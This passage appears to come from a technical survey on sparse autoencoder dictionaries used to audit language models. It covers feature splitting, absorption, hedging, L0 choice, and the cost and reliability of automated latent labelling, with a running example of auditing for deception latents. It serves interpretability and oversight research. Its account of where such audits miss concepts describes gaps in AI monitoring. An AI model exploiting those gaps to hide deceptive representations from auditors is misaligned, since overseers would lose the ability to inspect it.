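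The value of 0.05 comes from training SAEs on points spread over the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions. Such a sphere can absorb at least 10,000 latents before the gains stop, but these points all had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, as it does in real models, the gains stopped after about two latents per dimension. A curved concept in two dimensions would then take about four latents rather than thousands. They consider this result probably the strongest argument against severe tiling.

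Tiling occurs in real dictionaries, as the Llama results show, but there is no sign that it takes up most of a dictionary. Heavy tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, and Michaud and colleagues did not find a large share of these in Gemma Scope. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 means the same direction). In the one they examined, which had 262K latents, all of those neighbours were dead.

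### Transplanting latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed a test of whether a wider dictionary's latents carry new information. They add a latent from the wider dictionary to the narrower one and measure the reconstruction error. The error falls if the narrower dictionary was missing the information, and rises if it already had it, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice.

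One study trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The latent for the phrase "make sure" at width 1,536 is a clear case of a wider dictionary capturing information that a narrower one missed. The closest latent at width 768, which fires on words like "suggest" and "note", has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. The narrower dictionary also reconstructs activations particularly badly on tokens where the "make sure" latent fires.

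Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity instead. They class a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary is below 0.7, and otherwise as a version of one already there. Bussmann and Leask's earlier report on the same experiments, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the results of adding each of the 1,536 latents separately to the dictionary of 768.

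| Highest similarity to a narrower latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

The shortcut is reliable for latents classified as new, since 96% of them improved the reconstruction. It is much less reliable for the rest, because 32% of those also improved the reconstruction despite having a close counterpart. Adding all 657 new latents reduced the error by almost 10%. The complete dictionary of 1,536 latents has an error 18% lower than the dictionary of 768, so roughly half of the improvement came from latents with no close counterpart.

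The other latents can be exchanged but not simply added. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries whose similarity exceeded the threshold, then replaced each linked group from the narrower dictionary with its counterpart from the wider one. This almost always reduced the number of active latents per token, as expected if the finer latents exist mainly to satisfy the sparsity penalty. Some latents in the wider dictionary closely matched several in the narrower one, so they looked like combinations of those latents rather than pieces of one general latent.

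Bussmann and Leask also assembled a dictionary from the new latents at several widths and retrained its decoder. With 40,214 latents, it had a lower reconstruction error than their ordinary dictionary of 98,304. This suggests that many latents in the widest dictionary repeat information. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the assembled dictionaries activate far more latents on each token. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar width.

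### A dictionary of a dictionary

To see whether the latents of a wide dictionary are combinations of simpler parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, one for each of its 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent includes entries for sports, Ireland and words starting with R, and the latent for the Android operating system includes one for Californian cities. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given descriptions of the entries active for a latent and had to pick that latent's description from five options.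 It was correct for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% expected by chance. However, the four wrong options described random latents, so matching the general topic would often have been enough.

The entries also resemble the latents of an ordinary narrow dictionary. When Leask and colleagues replaced each entry with the most similar direction from an SAE of comparable width and retrained the encoder, the second SAE became only slightly less accurate. Much of the wide dictionary can therefore be described using the latents of a narrow one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible concepts, because narrow dictionaries omit some concepts and wide ones include combinations of them.

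These experiments do not show which level of detail the model uses. The second SAE leaves almost 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, and this remainder could contain what is specific to Einstein. The decomposition also describes where directions point, not how the model computes with them. Templeton and colleagues found that related concepts tend to have nearby directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a direction for Einstein might lie close to "scientist" and "German" even if the model treats Einstein as a single concept. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models, with dictionaries narrower than those for Claude.

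The threshold that separates new from old information also varies between models. Leask and colleagues had to lower it from 0.7 to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Bussmann and Leask call their original choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Reading fragments together

An auditor who finds eleven latents about deception may have found fewer than eleven kinds of deception, because an SAE can split one feature among several latents. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do this and still score well on standard evaluations. Splitting also makes a random sample of latents overrepresent the features that have split most.

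Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects latents one at a time, when each captures only a fragment of a concept, may find no meaning or invent a false one. For example, a latent that fires on years ending in 7 looks like a detail about digits until the auditor sees the latents for the other digits and the decades. Steering with a single latent is also unreliable, because changing one fragment can push the activation off the curve instead of along it. If an auditor suppresses one latent and the model's behaviour stays the same, other latents may still represent the concept.

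### Finding siblings by direction

Comparing decoder directions takes the least work of any way to find siblings, and it requires no text. The auditor calculates the cosine similarity between a latent and every other latent, then reads the closest ones together. This would work well for the San Francisco concept, whose fragments lie close to one another. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that latents with similar directions also tend to fire on the same text. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, similarity in direction accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired.

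No single threshold identifies every family, as a few constructed cases show.

| Pair of latents | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| "Blue square" and "blue" | 0.71 |
| "Blue square" and "blue circle" | 0.5 |
| Neighbours among 4 latents on a circle | 0 |
| Neighbours among 8 latents on a circle | 0.71 |
| Neighbours among 24 latents on a circle | 0.97 |

A latent that points along the average of n perpendicular directions of equal length has a similarity of 1/√n to each. The similarity is 0.71 for two directions, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. Bussmann and Leask report that a weekday latent at width 768 split into latents for individual days at width 49,152, and that the weekday latent is close to the average of the day latents. If the seven day latents were perpendicular, all of them would fall below a similarity threshold of 0.7 and count as new. In practice they probably share some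 direction, which raises their similarity to the weekday latent.

Makelov and colleagues describe another case that can mislead, a dictionary that represents a person's name as a large component for gender plus a small correction for the particular name. If the gender component has length 3 and the correction has length 1, at right angles to it, the correction has a similarity of only 0.32 to the complete name, so a search by direction would miss it. In a dictionary that stores complete names instead, two different names of the same gender would have a similarity of 0.9, although neither is a fragment of the other.

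### Finding siblings by firing pattern

Comparing when latents fire can reveal families whose directions differ, but latents in the same family may fire together or exclude one another. For example, the latents for final digit and decade both fire on a year, while those for Monday and Tuesday rarely fire on the same token.

Exclusion is hard to detect in a wide dictionary because most pairs of rare latents never fire together anyway. In a million-latent dictionary with an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in 10,500. Two unrelated latents that each fire at that rate would fire together about once in 110 million tokens. In a sample of ten million tokens, an auditor would expect no joint firings whether or not the two were siblings.

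A narrower dictionary for the same layer avoids this problem. The auditor finds a general latent in it, collects the tokens on which that latent fires, and lists the wide dictionary's latents that fire on the same tokens. The latents for Monday and Tuesday would then both appear under "weekday" even though they never fire together. The list will also include latents that fire on almost every token and latents for other topics that tend to occur in the same text, so the auditor still has to read it.

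Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping latents, using the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. Similarity of decoder directions failed to recover the groups, and so did ordinary correlation between firing strengths. Two measures worked better. One is the probability that a latent fires given that another does. The other comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

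p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. A large positive or negative value suggests that the two latents belong to the same family.

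The test covered only nine latents, but the Ising method also worked when no target concepts were specified. On a Llama dictionary, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, plus an unexpected group for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping unreliable because many latents respond to several concepts at once, which blurs the boundaries between groups.

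## Why a general latent misses specific cases

An auditor who finds a latent for a general concept cannot assume that it fires on every example, even if it fires on many, because more specific latents may have absorbed some cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They traced it to the pressure for sparsity and found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

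### One parent and one child

Suppose a parent concept, such as "starts with S", sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with a child concept, such as the word "short", which never occurs without the parent. Let the parent's direction u and the child's direction v be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each concept have strength 1 whenever it is present. The activation is u on tokens with only the parent, u + v on tokens with both, and zero otherwise.

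Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents and no offsets, which differ only in a number δ between 0 and 1:

parent latent: encoder u − δv, decoder u

child latent: encoder v, decoder v + δu

At δ = 0, each latent matches its concept. As δ rises, the child latent's decoder includes more of the parent's direction, and the parent latent responds less when the child is present.

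On a token with only the parent, the parent latent fires at strength 1 and the child latent does not fire, so the reconstruction is u. On a token with both parent and child, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v. This is exact for every δ, so δ cannot be chosen by comparing reconstruction errors.

The sparsity penalty does. The strengths add up to 1 on tokens with only the parent and to 2 − δ on tokens with both. If these tokens have probabilities p10 and p11, the expected penalty, before multiplying by its weight λ, is:

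p11(2 − δ) + p10

This falls as δ rises. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with the child on 10%, so p10 = 0.4 and p11 = 0.1. In the table, recall is the share of the parent's occurrences on which the parent latent fires.

| δ | Parent latent's strength when the child is present | Expected penalty | Penalty with unit-length decoders | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% |
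| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 80% |

At δ = 1 the parent latent misses every token that contains the child. Its precision is still perfect because every token it fires on contains the parent, so an auditor who read only those tokens would see nothing wrong.

Only part of the reduction in the penalty comes from the child latent's longer decoder direction, which has length √(1 + δ²), or 1.41 at δ = 1. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the child latent has to fire more strongly to compensate, and the expected penalty becomes p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10. This penalty also falls all the way to δ = 1, although absorption now lowers it by about 0.06 instead of 0.10. The penalty used for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries creates the same incentive for absorption.

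Shi and colleagues stress that the derivation compares only dictionaries within this family, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The derivation also assumes perpendicular directions, fixed strengths and no offsets. Dorrell's condition for an optimal dictionary goes somewhat further. It rules out every δ below 1, because the parent latent would then fire wherever the child latent does. The dictionary at δ = 1 satisfies the condition.

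### What happens in training

Chanin and colleagues checked the derivation by training a dictionary of four latents on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each latent learned one of them. When one concept occurred only with another, training produced the absorbed solution for that pair and left the other two latents correct. The dictionary had as many latents as concepts, so a shortage of latents can't explain the gap.

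Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the parent's strength varied, and the child latent could not match it because it adds a fixed mixture of the two directions. The parent latent made up the difference by firing weakly, at 0.22 when the parent had strength 1 and 0.12 when it had strength 0.9. It did not fire at 0.75. When 5% of the child's occurrences lacked the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on tokens with both. Weak firing may therefore mean that a more specific latent is active rather than that the concept is weakly present. In a dictionary whose latents have firing thresholds, such as Gemma Scope, a latent that would otherwise fire weakly may not fire at all.

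Absorption also occurs in dictionaries that limit the number of active latents without penalising their strengths. Chanin and colleagues trained one with an average budget of 2 active latents per token on data with an average of 2.14 concepts per token. The child concept appears in 24% of tokens. Full absorption stops the parent latent from firing on those tokens, which lowers the average number of active latents needed from 2.14 to 1.9, within the budget.

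Width matters because a narrow dictionary has no latent for "short" that could fire in place of the general one. Suppose a parent concept occurs on 1% of tokens and has 10,000 children whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 16,384 live latents would have latents for about 17 of these children, which make up 35% of the parent's occurrences. A dictionary with 1,048,576 live latents would have them for about 1,070 children, which make up 77%. If every child latent absorbed the parent completely, moving from the narrower dictionary to the wider one would reduce the parent latent's recall from 65% to 23%. Researchers have measured smaller losses than this worst case.

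### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. They gave the model a few words, each followed by its first letter, and then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They recorded the activation on the new word and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for evaluation. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

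The latents of the Gemma Scope dictionaries had lower F1 scores than the probes throughout. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it equals 1 only if both are perfect. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0.

In one layer 3 dictionary with 16K latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

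Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation test, which showed that the model uses this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the part of latent 1085 that represents the first letter, not on other information it carries about the word.

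Gaps like this may also make steering less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave for a word by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on one for another letter. This worked better with 16K latents than with 65K. Even where the average result was good, the edit worked completely for some words and not at all for others.

### How often absorption occurs

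Chanin and colleagues allow for ordinary splitting when they count absorbed cases. One dictionary, for example, has separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, which together cover the letter well. So they first collect all the main latents for a letter, adding another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. They then find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents, and run an ablation test on up to 200 of these words per letter.

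A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect passes two tests. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The absorption rate is then:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words with the letter that the probe classifies correctly

The average rate rose with both width and sparsity, reaching about 0.35 in the worst dictionaries. At that rate, the main latents miss at least 35% of the words the probe recognises. Rates also varied widely between letters.

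The measure probably undercounts because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the first letter to the answer's position, so removing a latent on the original word has little effect. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, though they say a range of values gives similar results. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has estimated how often the measure counts a case wrongly.

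The 0.35 rate also comes from an unusual concept, a word's first letter. Thousands of words start with each letter, and many are common enough to have their own latents. A concept such as concealing a motive may have fewer latents for its specific forms, or those forms may be harder to list. Its rate could be lower or higher, and these experiments can't show which.

### Label scores rise while absorption worsens

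*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of width across seven SAE designs, using more than 200 dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, all trained on the same 500 million tokens. It revised the absorption measure to include partial and shared cases. For each word, the score is the share of the latents' total contribution along the probe's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latent adds 3 units and others add 1, the score is 25%.

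This version works at every layer because it needs no ablation, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the contribution. With Karvonen and colleagues' settings, any latent that adds a positive amount along the probe's direction can count as absorption, so some of the measured absorption may be accidental overlap.

In the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over dictionaries with an L0 between 40 and 200, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents had these effects:

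| Measure | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions when it runs on the reconstruction | better for all seven designs |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | better for all seven designs |
| Absorption | worse for six designs, with only minor degradation for the nested (Matryoshka) design |

A label can score well even if its latent has large gaps, because the test rarely includes texts that would reveal absorption, which are texts that contain the concept but do not activate the latent. In the test, a language model reads each latent's label and predicts which of 14 short texts activate the latent. Four of the texts do, and the other ten are random, so they seldom contain the concept.

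The sweep also has weaknesses. Every dictionary was trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones may have been further from fully trained. Pythia-160M, the smaller model in the benchmark, showed substantially different patterns on measures that rely on known concepts, including absorption. Shi and colleagues note that a later audit of the benchmark's reliability did not examine the absorption score.

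### Gaps in latents of every kind

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test that works for any latent that fires often enough, not only those for first letters, and needs no list of concepts. They collect 15 text excerpts that activate a latent and ask OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

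In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 at 65K latents to 0.85 to 0.87 at 1 million. It also fell with width in all seven designs from SAEBench, including the nested one. Some latents with high label scores still had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9 in a million-latent dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

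The misses do not seem to happen because the new texts are poor imitations. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

These averages leave out the latents an auditor may care about most. Tian and colleagues tested only latents that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of those examples. At a width of 1 million, these conditions excluded 79% of latents.

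A latent can also miss a case for reasons other than absorption. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 dictionaries that keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input. They measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For their rarer latents, this share fell from 64.5% at k = 32 to 49.7% at k = 128. It varied by only about 2 percentage points across widths from 3,072 to 12,288.

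They identify the cutoff as the cause. At a high k, many selected latents score only slightly above the highest-scoring excluded latent, so a change of wording can reverse the order. In one dictionary, 94% of the instances closest to the cutoff disappeared under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

This conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rises with L0. The two studies used different tests, and Huang and colleagues covered a much smaller range of widths. Their "rare" latents fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, a rate that would be very high in a million-latent dictionary. Their result is a good reason to check the cutoff before attributing missed cases to absorption, but it does not show that width is harmless at the scale of Gemma Scope.

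### The opposite error in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones, but it can have too few to represent two correlated concepts separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that such a dictionary mixes part of one concept into the latent for the other.

Suppose the dictionary has only one latent for both the parent and the child from the derivation. If the latent points along u, it misses the child on 10% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.10. The error is lowest, at 0.076, when the latent also includes about 0.24 times as much of v as of u. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained such a latent on data with the same proportions and found a mixture of about one part v to four parts u.

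The mixed latent fires whenever the parent is present, so its recall is perfect. But on tokens with only the parent, its reconstruction includes the child at a strength of about 0.22. An auditor who steered with this latent would also add some of the child. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so mixing it in does not make the latent fire more often.

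| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the incentive | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | wider | narrower |
| Relation between the concepts | one occurs only, or nearly only, with the other | any correlation, positive or negative |
| Effect on the general latent | does not fire on some cases | mixes in part of another concept |

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and an unextended copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the concepts the new ones learned, the old latents' decoder directions should lose those parts. In one case, a new latent learned links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use.

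Hedging was far more severe at widths of 4,096 and below. It shrank as width grew but was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested.

Absorption and hedging can occur in the same dictionary, even around the same general concept. Specific concepts common enough to have their own latents can absorb the general concept, while those too rare to have one can mix into its latent. A wider dictionary gives some of these rarer concepts their own latents, which can then cause absorption instead of hedging. Absorption can occur even when every concept has a latent, as it did in the four-latent dictionary that Chanin and colleagues trained. Nested designs reduce absorption by making small parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activation alone, but this increases hedging in those parts.

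### How many latents should fire

L0 affects both errors. Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0 and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their measures. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that the number of concepts present on an average token determines the correct L0.

One experiment used artificial data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered all the concepts. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated concepts. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many remained correct.

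A developer choosing between the dictionaries by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the true directions had 4.88. When too few latents are active, each one reconstructs more if it also includes part of other concepts that tend to occur with its own. It may also include a negative amount of concepts that tend not to occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a small negative component for Harry Potter.

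Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents on a given token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which decoder directions are, on average, closest to perpendicular. On Gemma 2 2B, this L0 agreed with the one at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used dictionaries is too low.

A strong enough penalty can also make it cheaper to leave out specific concepts altogether. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a single shared direction costs less than separate latents for k related concepts that are present together:

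λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Here λ is the penalty for each active latent and α is the size of what distinguishes each concept from the shared direction. For three concepts and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. Zhang and colleagues also call this collapse "absorption", but it merges the specific concepts and leaves no gap in a general latent.

### Testing recall on labelled cases

The most direct check is to collect texts that contain the concept, run them through the encoder and count how often the latent fires. Choosing the texts by type works better than sampling at random, because absorption stops the latent from firing on whole types of case. A type that makes up 1% of a concept's occurrences has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and if it appears once, the single miss looks like noise. For deception, an auditor might take 20 cases of each type, such as false claims about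 test results, hidden motives and invented sources, and calculate recall separately for each.

The auditor should record whether the latent fires and how strongly, since a type on which it is consistently weak may be partly absorbed. In a dictionary with a fixed number of active latents, checking the scores before the cutoff also helps, because a latent that just missed the cutoff on one wording may fire on another.

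Without labelled cases, an auditor can use generated texts, as Tian and colleagues do. But these imitate texts on which the latent already fires. For latent 6510, the original texts would not include "short", so the generated ones might not either. A high score shows that the latent is consistent on the kind of text it responds to, but the auditor's concept may be broader.

### Finding the latents that cover the gaps

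With labelled cases, the auditor can also find the latents that took over from the general one. The auditor trains a probe on these cases and collects those that the probe recognises but the general latent misses. On each of these, every active latent i contributes fᵢ(x) dᵢ · q along the probe's direction q, and the latents with the largest contributions are the candidates. Decoder similarity alone would be a poor guide, since latent 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 but mattered because it fired so strongly. The auditor can then test whether the model uses a candidate's contribution by ablating the candidate with and without the probe's direction.

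Looking for latents that fire together does not solve the problem. A common test treats one latent as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), this test tends to make very frequent latents the parents of many unrelated ones. It also fails on absorbed pairs, because the parent does not fire where the child does.

After finding the candidates, the auditor can treat them and the general latent as one detector and measure its recall on new cases. If the specific concepts occur only with the general one, adding their latents doesn't lower precision. But the group may become large, and it covers only the types the auditor thought to collect. If the only aim is detection, the probe may be enough, since it outperformed the first-letter latents in every Gemma Scope dictionary.

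A latent's silence is weak evidence that a concept is absent, and how weak depends on the type of case. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage is deceptive, and that the deception latent has 80% recall and never fires on honest passages. If its misses are random, silence lowers the probability to 17%. If another latent has absorbed that type of passage, the deception latent would be silent whether or not the passage is deceptive, so the probability stays at 50%.

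## What it costs to read every latent and what a sample proves

An auditor who wants to rule out a concern has to examine every live latent, and the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million of them for one layer. People can't read that many, so researchers use language models to label the latents and test the labels. At published prices, this would cost from tens of thousands of dollars to a little over a million. A random sample costs far less to read, but it can only rule out concerns that involve many latents.

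### How a latent gets its label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) set out a procedure that several later projects, including SAEBench, follow. The procedure is to run text through the model and its dictionary and record where each latent fires. The paper used 10 million tokens, in passages of 256. In dictionaries of 131K latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents never fired on this text and another 15% fired at most 200 times. Only 1% never fired on text closer to the dictionaries' training data, so an auditor who chooses the wrong text can miss a sizeable part of a dictionary.

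Collecting examples of rare latents takes much more text. By the frequency rule, a concept that occurs about once in 12 million tokens has an even chance of having a latent in a dictionary with 12 million live latents. Finding 40 examples of that concept would take about 480 million tokens.

A language model then reads a selection of the examples and writes a short description. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 examples of 32 tokens each. They marked the tokens where the latent fired and listed the strength of each firing. Labels based on the strongest examples were concise but fitted weaker firings badly, while labels based on examples from the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful.

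In a test that Paulo and colleagues call detection, a model that has not been shown the latent's activity uses the label to predict which of several new texts activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. In an older test called simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, which costs at least five times as much.

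Karvonen and colleagues use a shorter version of this procedure in SAEBench. They choose 1,000 live latents at random, collect examples from 2 million tokens, and use GPT-4o mini for both the labelling and the detection test. The test for each latent uses 14 texts, four of which activate it. Two of those four are the latent's strongest examples, and the other two are sampled with a bias towards strong activation. The latent's score is the share of the 14 texts predicted correctly.

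### The bill for one layer

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 latents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Scoring cost more than labeling ($45 versus $5) because the model reads 40 passages to write a label but 200 to test it, 100 for detection and 100 for fuzzing.

That comes to about 9.3 cents per latent. At this rate, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents would cost about $97,000, and one of 12 million would cost about $1.1 million. A person who spent one minute on each of the 12 million would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years.

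Cheaper models lower these costs considerably. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of the same two tests, also with 100 texts each, for Llama 3.1 70B and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI, the research group most of them belong to, published prices for GPT-4o mini in July 2024. Its scoring price covers a test with five texts, so the table multiplies it by 40 to match the 200 texts in the other estimates.

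| Model and work | 1,048,576 latents | 12 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two tests without labelling | $123,000 | $1.4 million |
| GPT-4.1, labels and two tests | $97,000 | $1.1 million |
| GPT-4.1, labels only | $9,700 | $111,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, labels and two tests | $13,500 | $154,000 |
| GPT-4o mini, labels and two tests | $5,400 | $62,000 |

These prices date from 2024 and 2025, and they exclude the compute cost of running the audited model and collecting examples. The cheaper models may be good enough for writing labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored about as well as labels written by a person. Using a smaller model to test the labels lowered the scores.

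Skipping the test of the labels saves most of the money. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling costs $200 per million latents with Llama, or $2,400 for 12 million. That looks low, because the examples alone come to 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost about $440 per million latents at the price per token in their scoring estimates. Even at twice their estimate, labelling would be a small part of the total cost with Llama.

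Searching the finished labels costs even less. EleutherAI's labels average 30 tokens, so 12 million of them would be 360 million tokens, which Llama could read for about $120 at the same price per token. Most of the cost of a full reading therefore comes from checking whether the labels are right.

Auditing a whole model multiplies the cost by the number of layers. Labelling and scoring the Qwen Team's 5.2 million latents across the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B would cost about $485,000 at the GPT-4.1 rate or $27,000 at the GPT-4o mini rate, and one person would need about 44 working years to read them. A model with 60 layers and 12 million live latents in each would have 720 million, which would cost about $67 million to label and score with GPT-4.1 or $3.7 million with GPT-4o mini, unless the auditor filtered the list first.

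### What a high score leaves open

Scores on the SAEBench test look better than they are, because ten of the 14 texts are random and rarely activate the latent. A model that ignored the label and always answered "none of them" would score about 0.71. For one Gemma Scope dictionary with 65K latents, the average score is 0.84, less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score.

A test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts removes this problem but is still a poor guide to how the label would perform on ordinary text. Suppose a model using the label correctly picks out 90% of the texts that activate the latent and wrongly picks out 5% of those that do not. It would score 92.5% on the balanced test. But Paulo and colleagues note that a typical latent fires on fewer than 0.01% of contexts. Among a million passages, 100 of which activate the latent, the model would correctly pick out 90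 and wrongly pick out about 50,000.

Testing on random texts can also miss a label that is too broad. EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would still do well on the test, since few random texts contain the word. EleutherAI suggests also testing labels on texts that activate latents with similar directions, which would be harder to tell apart from the latent's own texts. These harder tests matter more in a wide dictionary, where feature splitting produces many similar latents.

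Labels can also be too narrow, or describe the wrong aspect of the examples. In the Andrylie study, the model used the labels to find 64% of the firing examples, and 85% of the examples it picked were correct. Andrylie and colleagues had chosen these latents because each fires mainly on one language, but GPT-4.1 described one English latent as responding to conversational and narrative fragments and another to structural elements of formal writing. Neither label mentions English, so an auditor who searched the labels for that word would miss both latents.

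Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection, and 0.32 for a test that only compares numerical summaries of the label and the texts. That last test costs $500 per million latents, but an auditor could use it only for a rough first sort.

Newer methods aim to improve the labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have a model propose competing descriptions and write prompts to test them, and report better results than from a single attempt. This repeated testing adds model calls for every latent, so it suits a shortlist better than a list of 12 million. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace free text with a structured language, which gives equally accurate but shorter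 and more consistent labels. That consistency should make a label search more reliable.

### How noisy the scores are

A dictionary's average score is fairly stable from sample to sample. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the SAEBench labelling test five times on the 65K Gemma Scope dictionary, drawing a new sample of 1,000 latents each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Reusing the same 1,000 latents reduced the standard deviation to 0.002, so most of the variation came from the choice of latents.

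Chanin calculates how far apart two dictionaries must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation between runs

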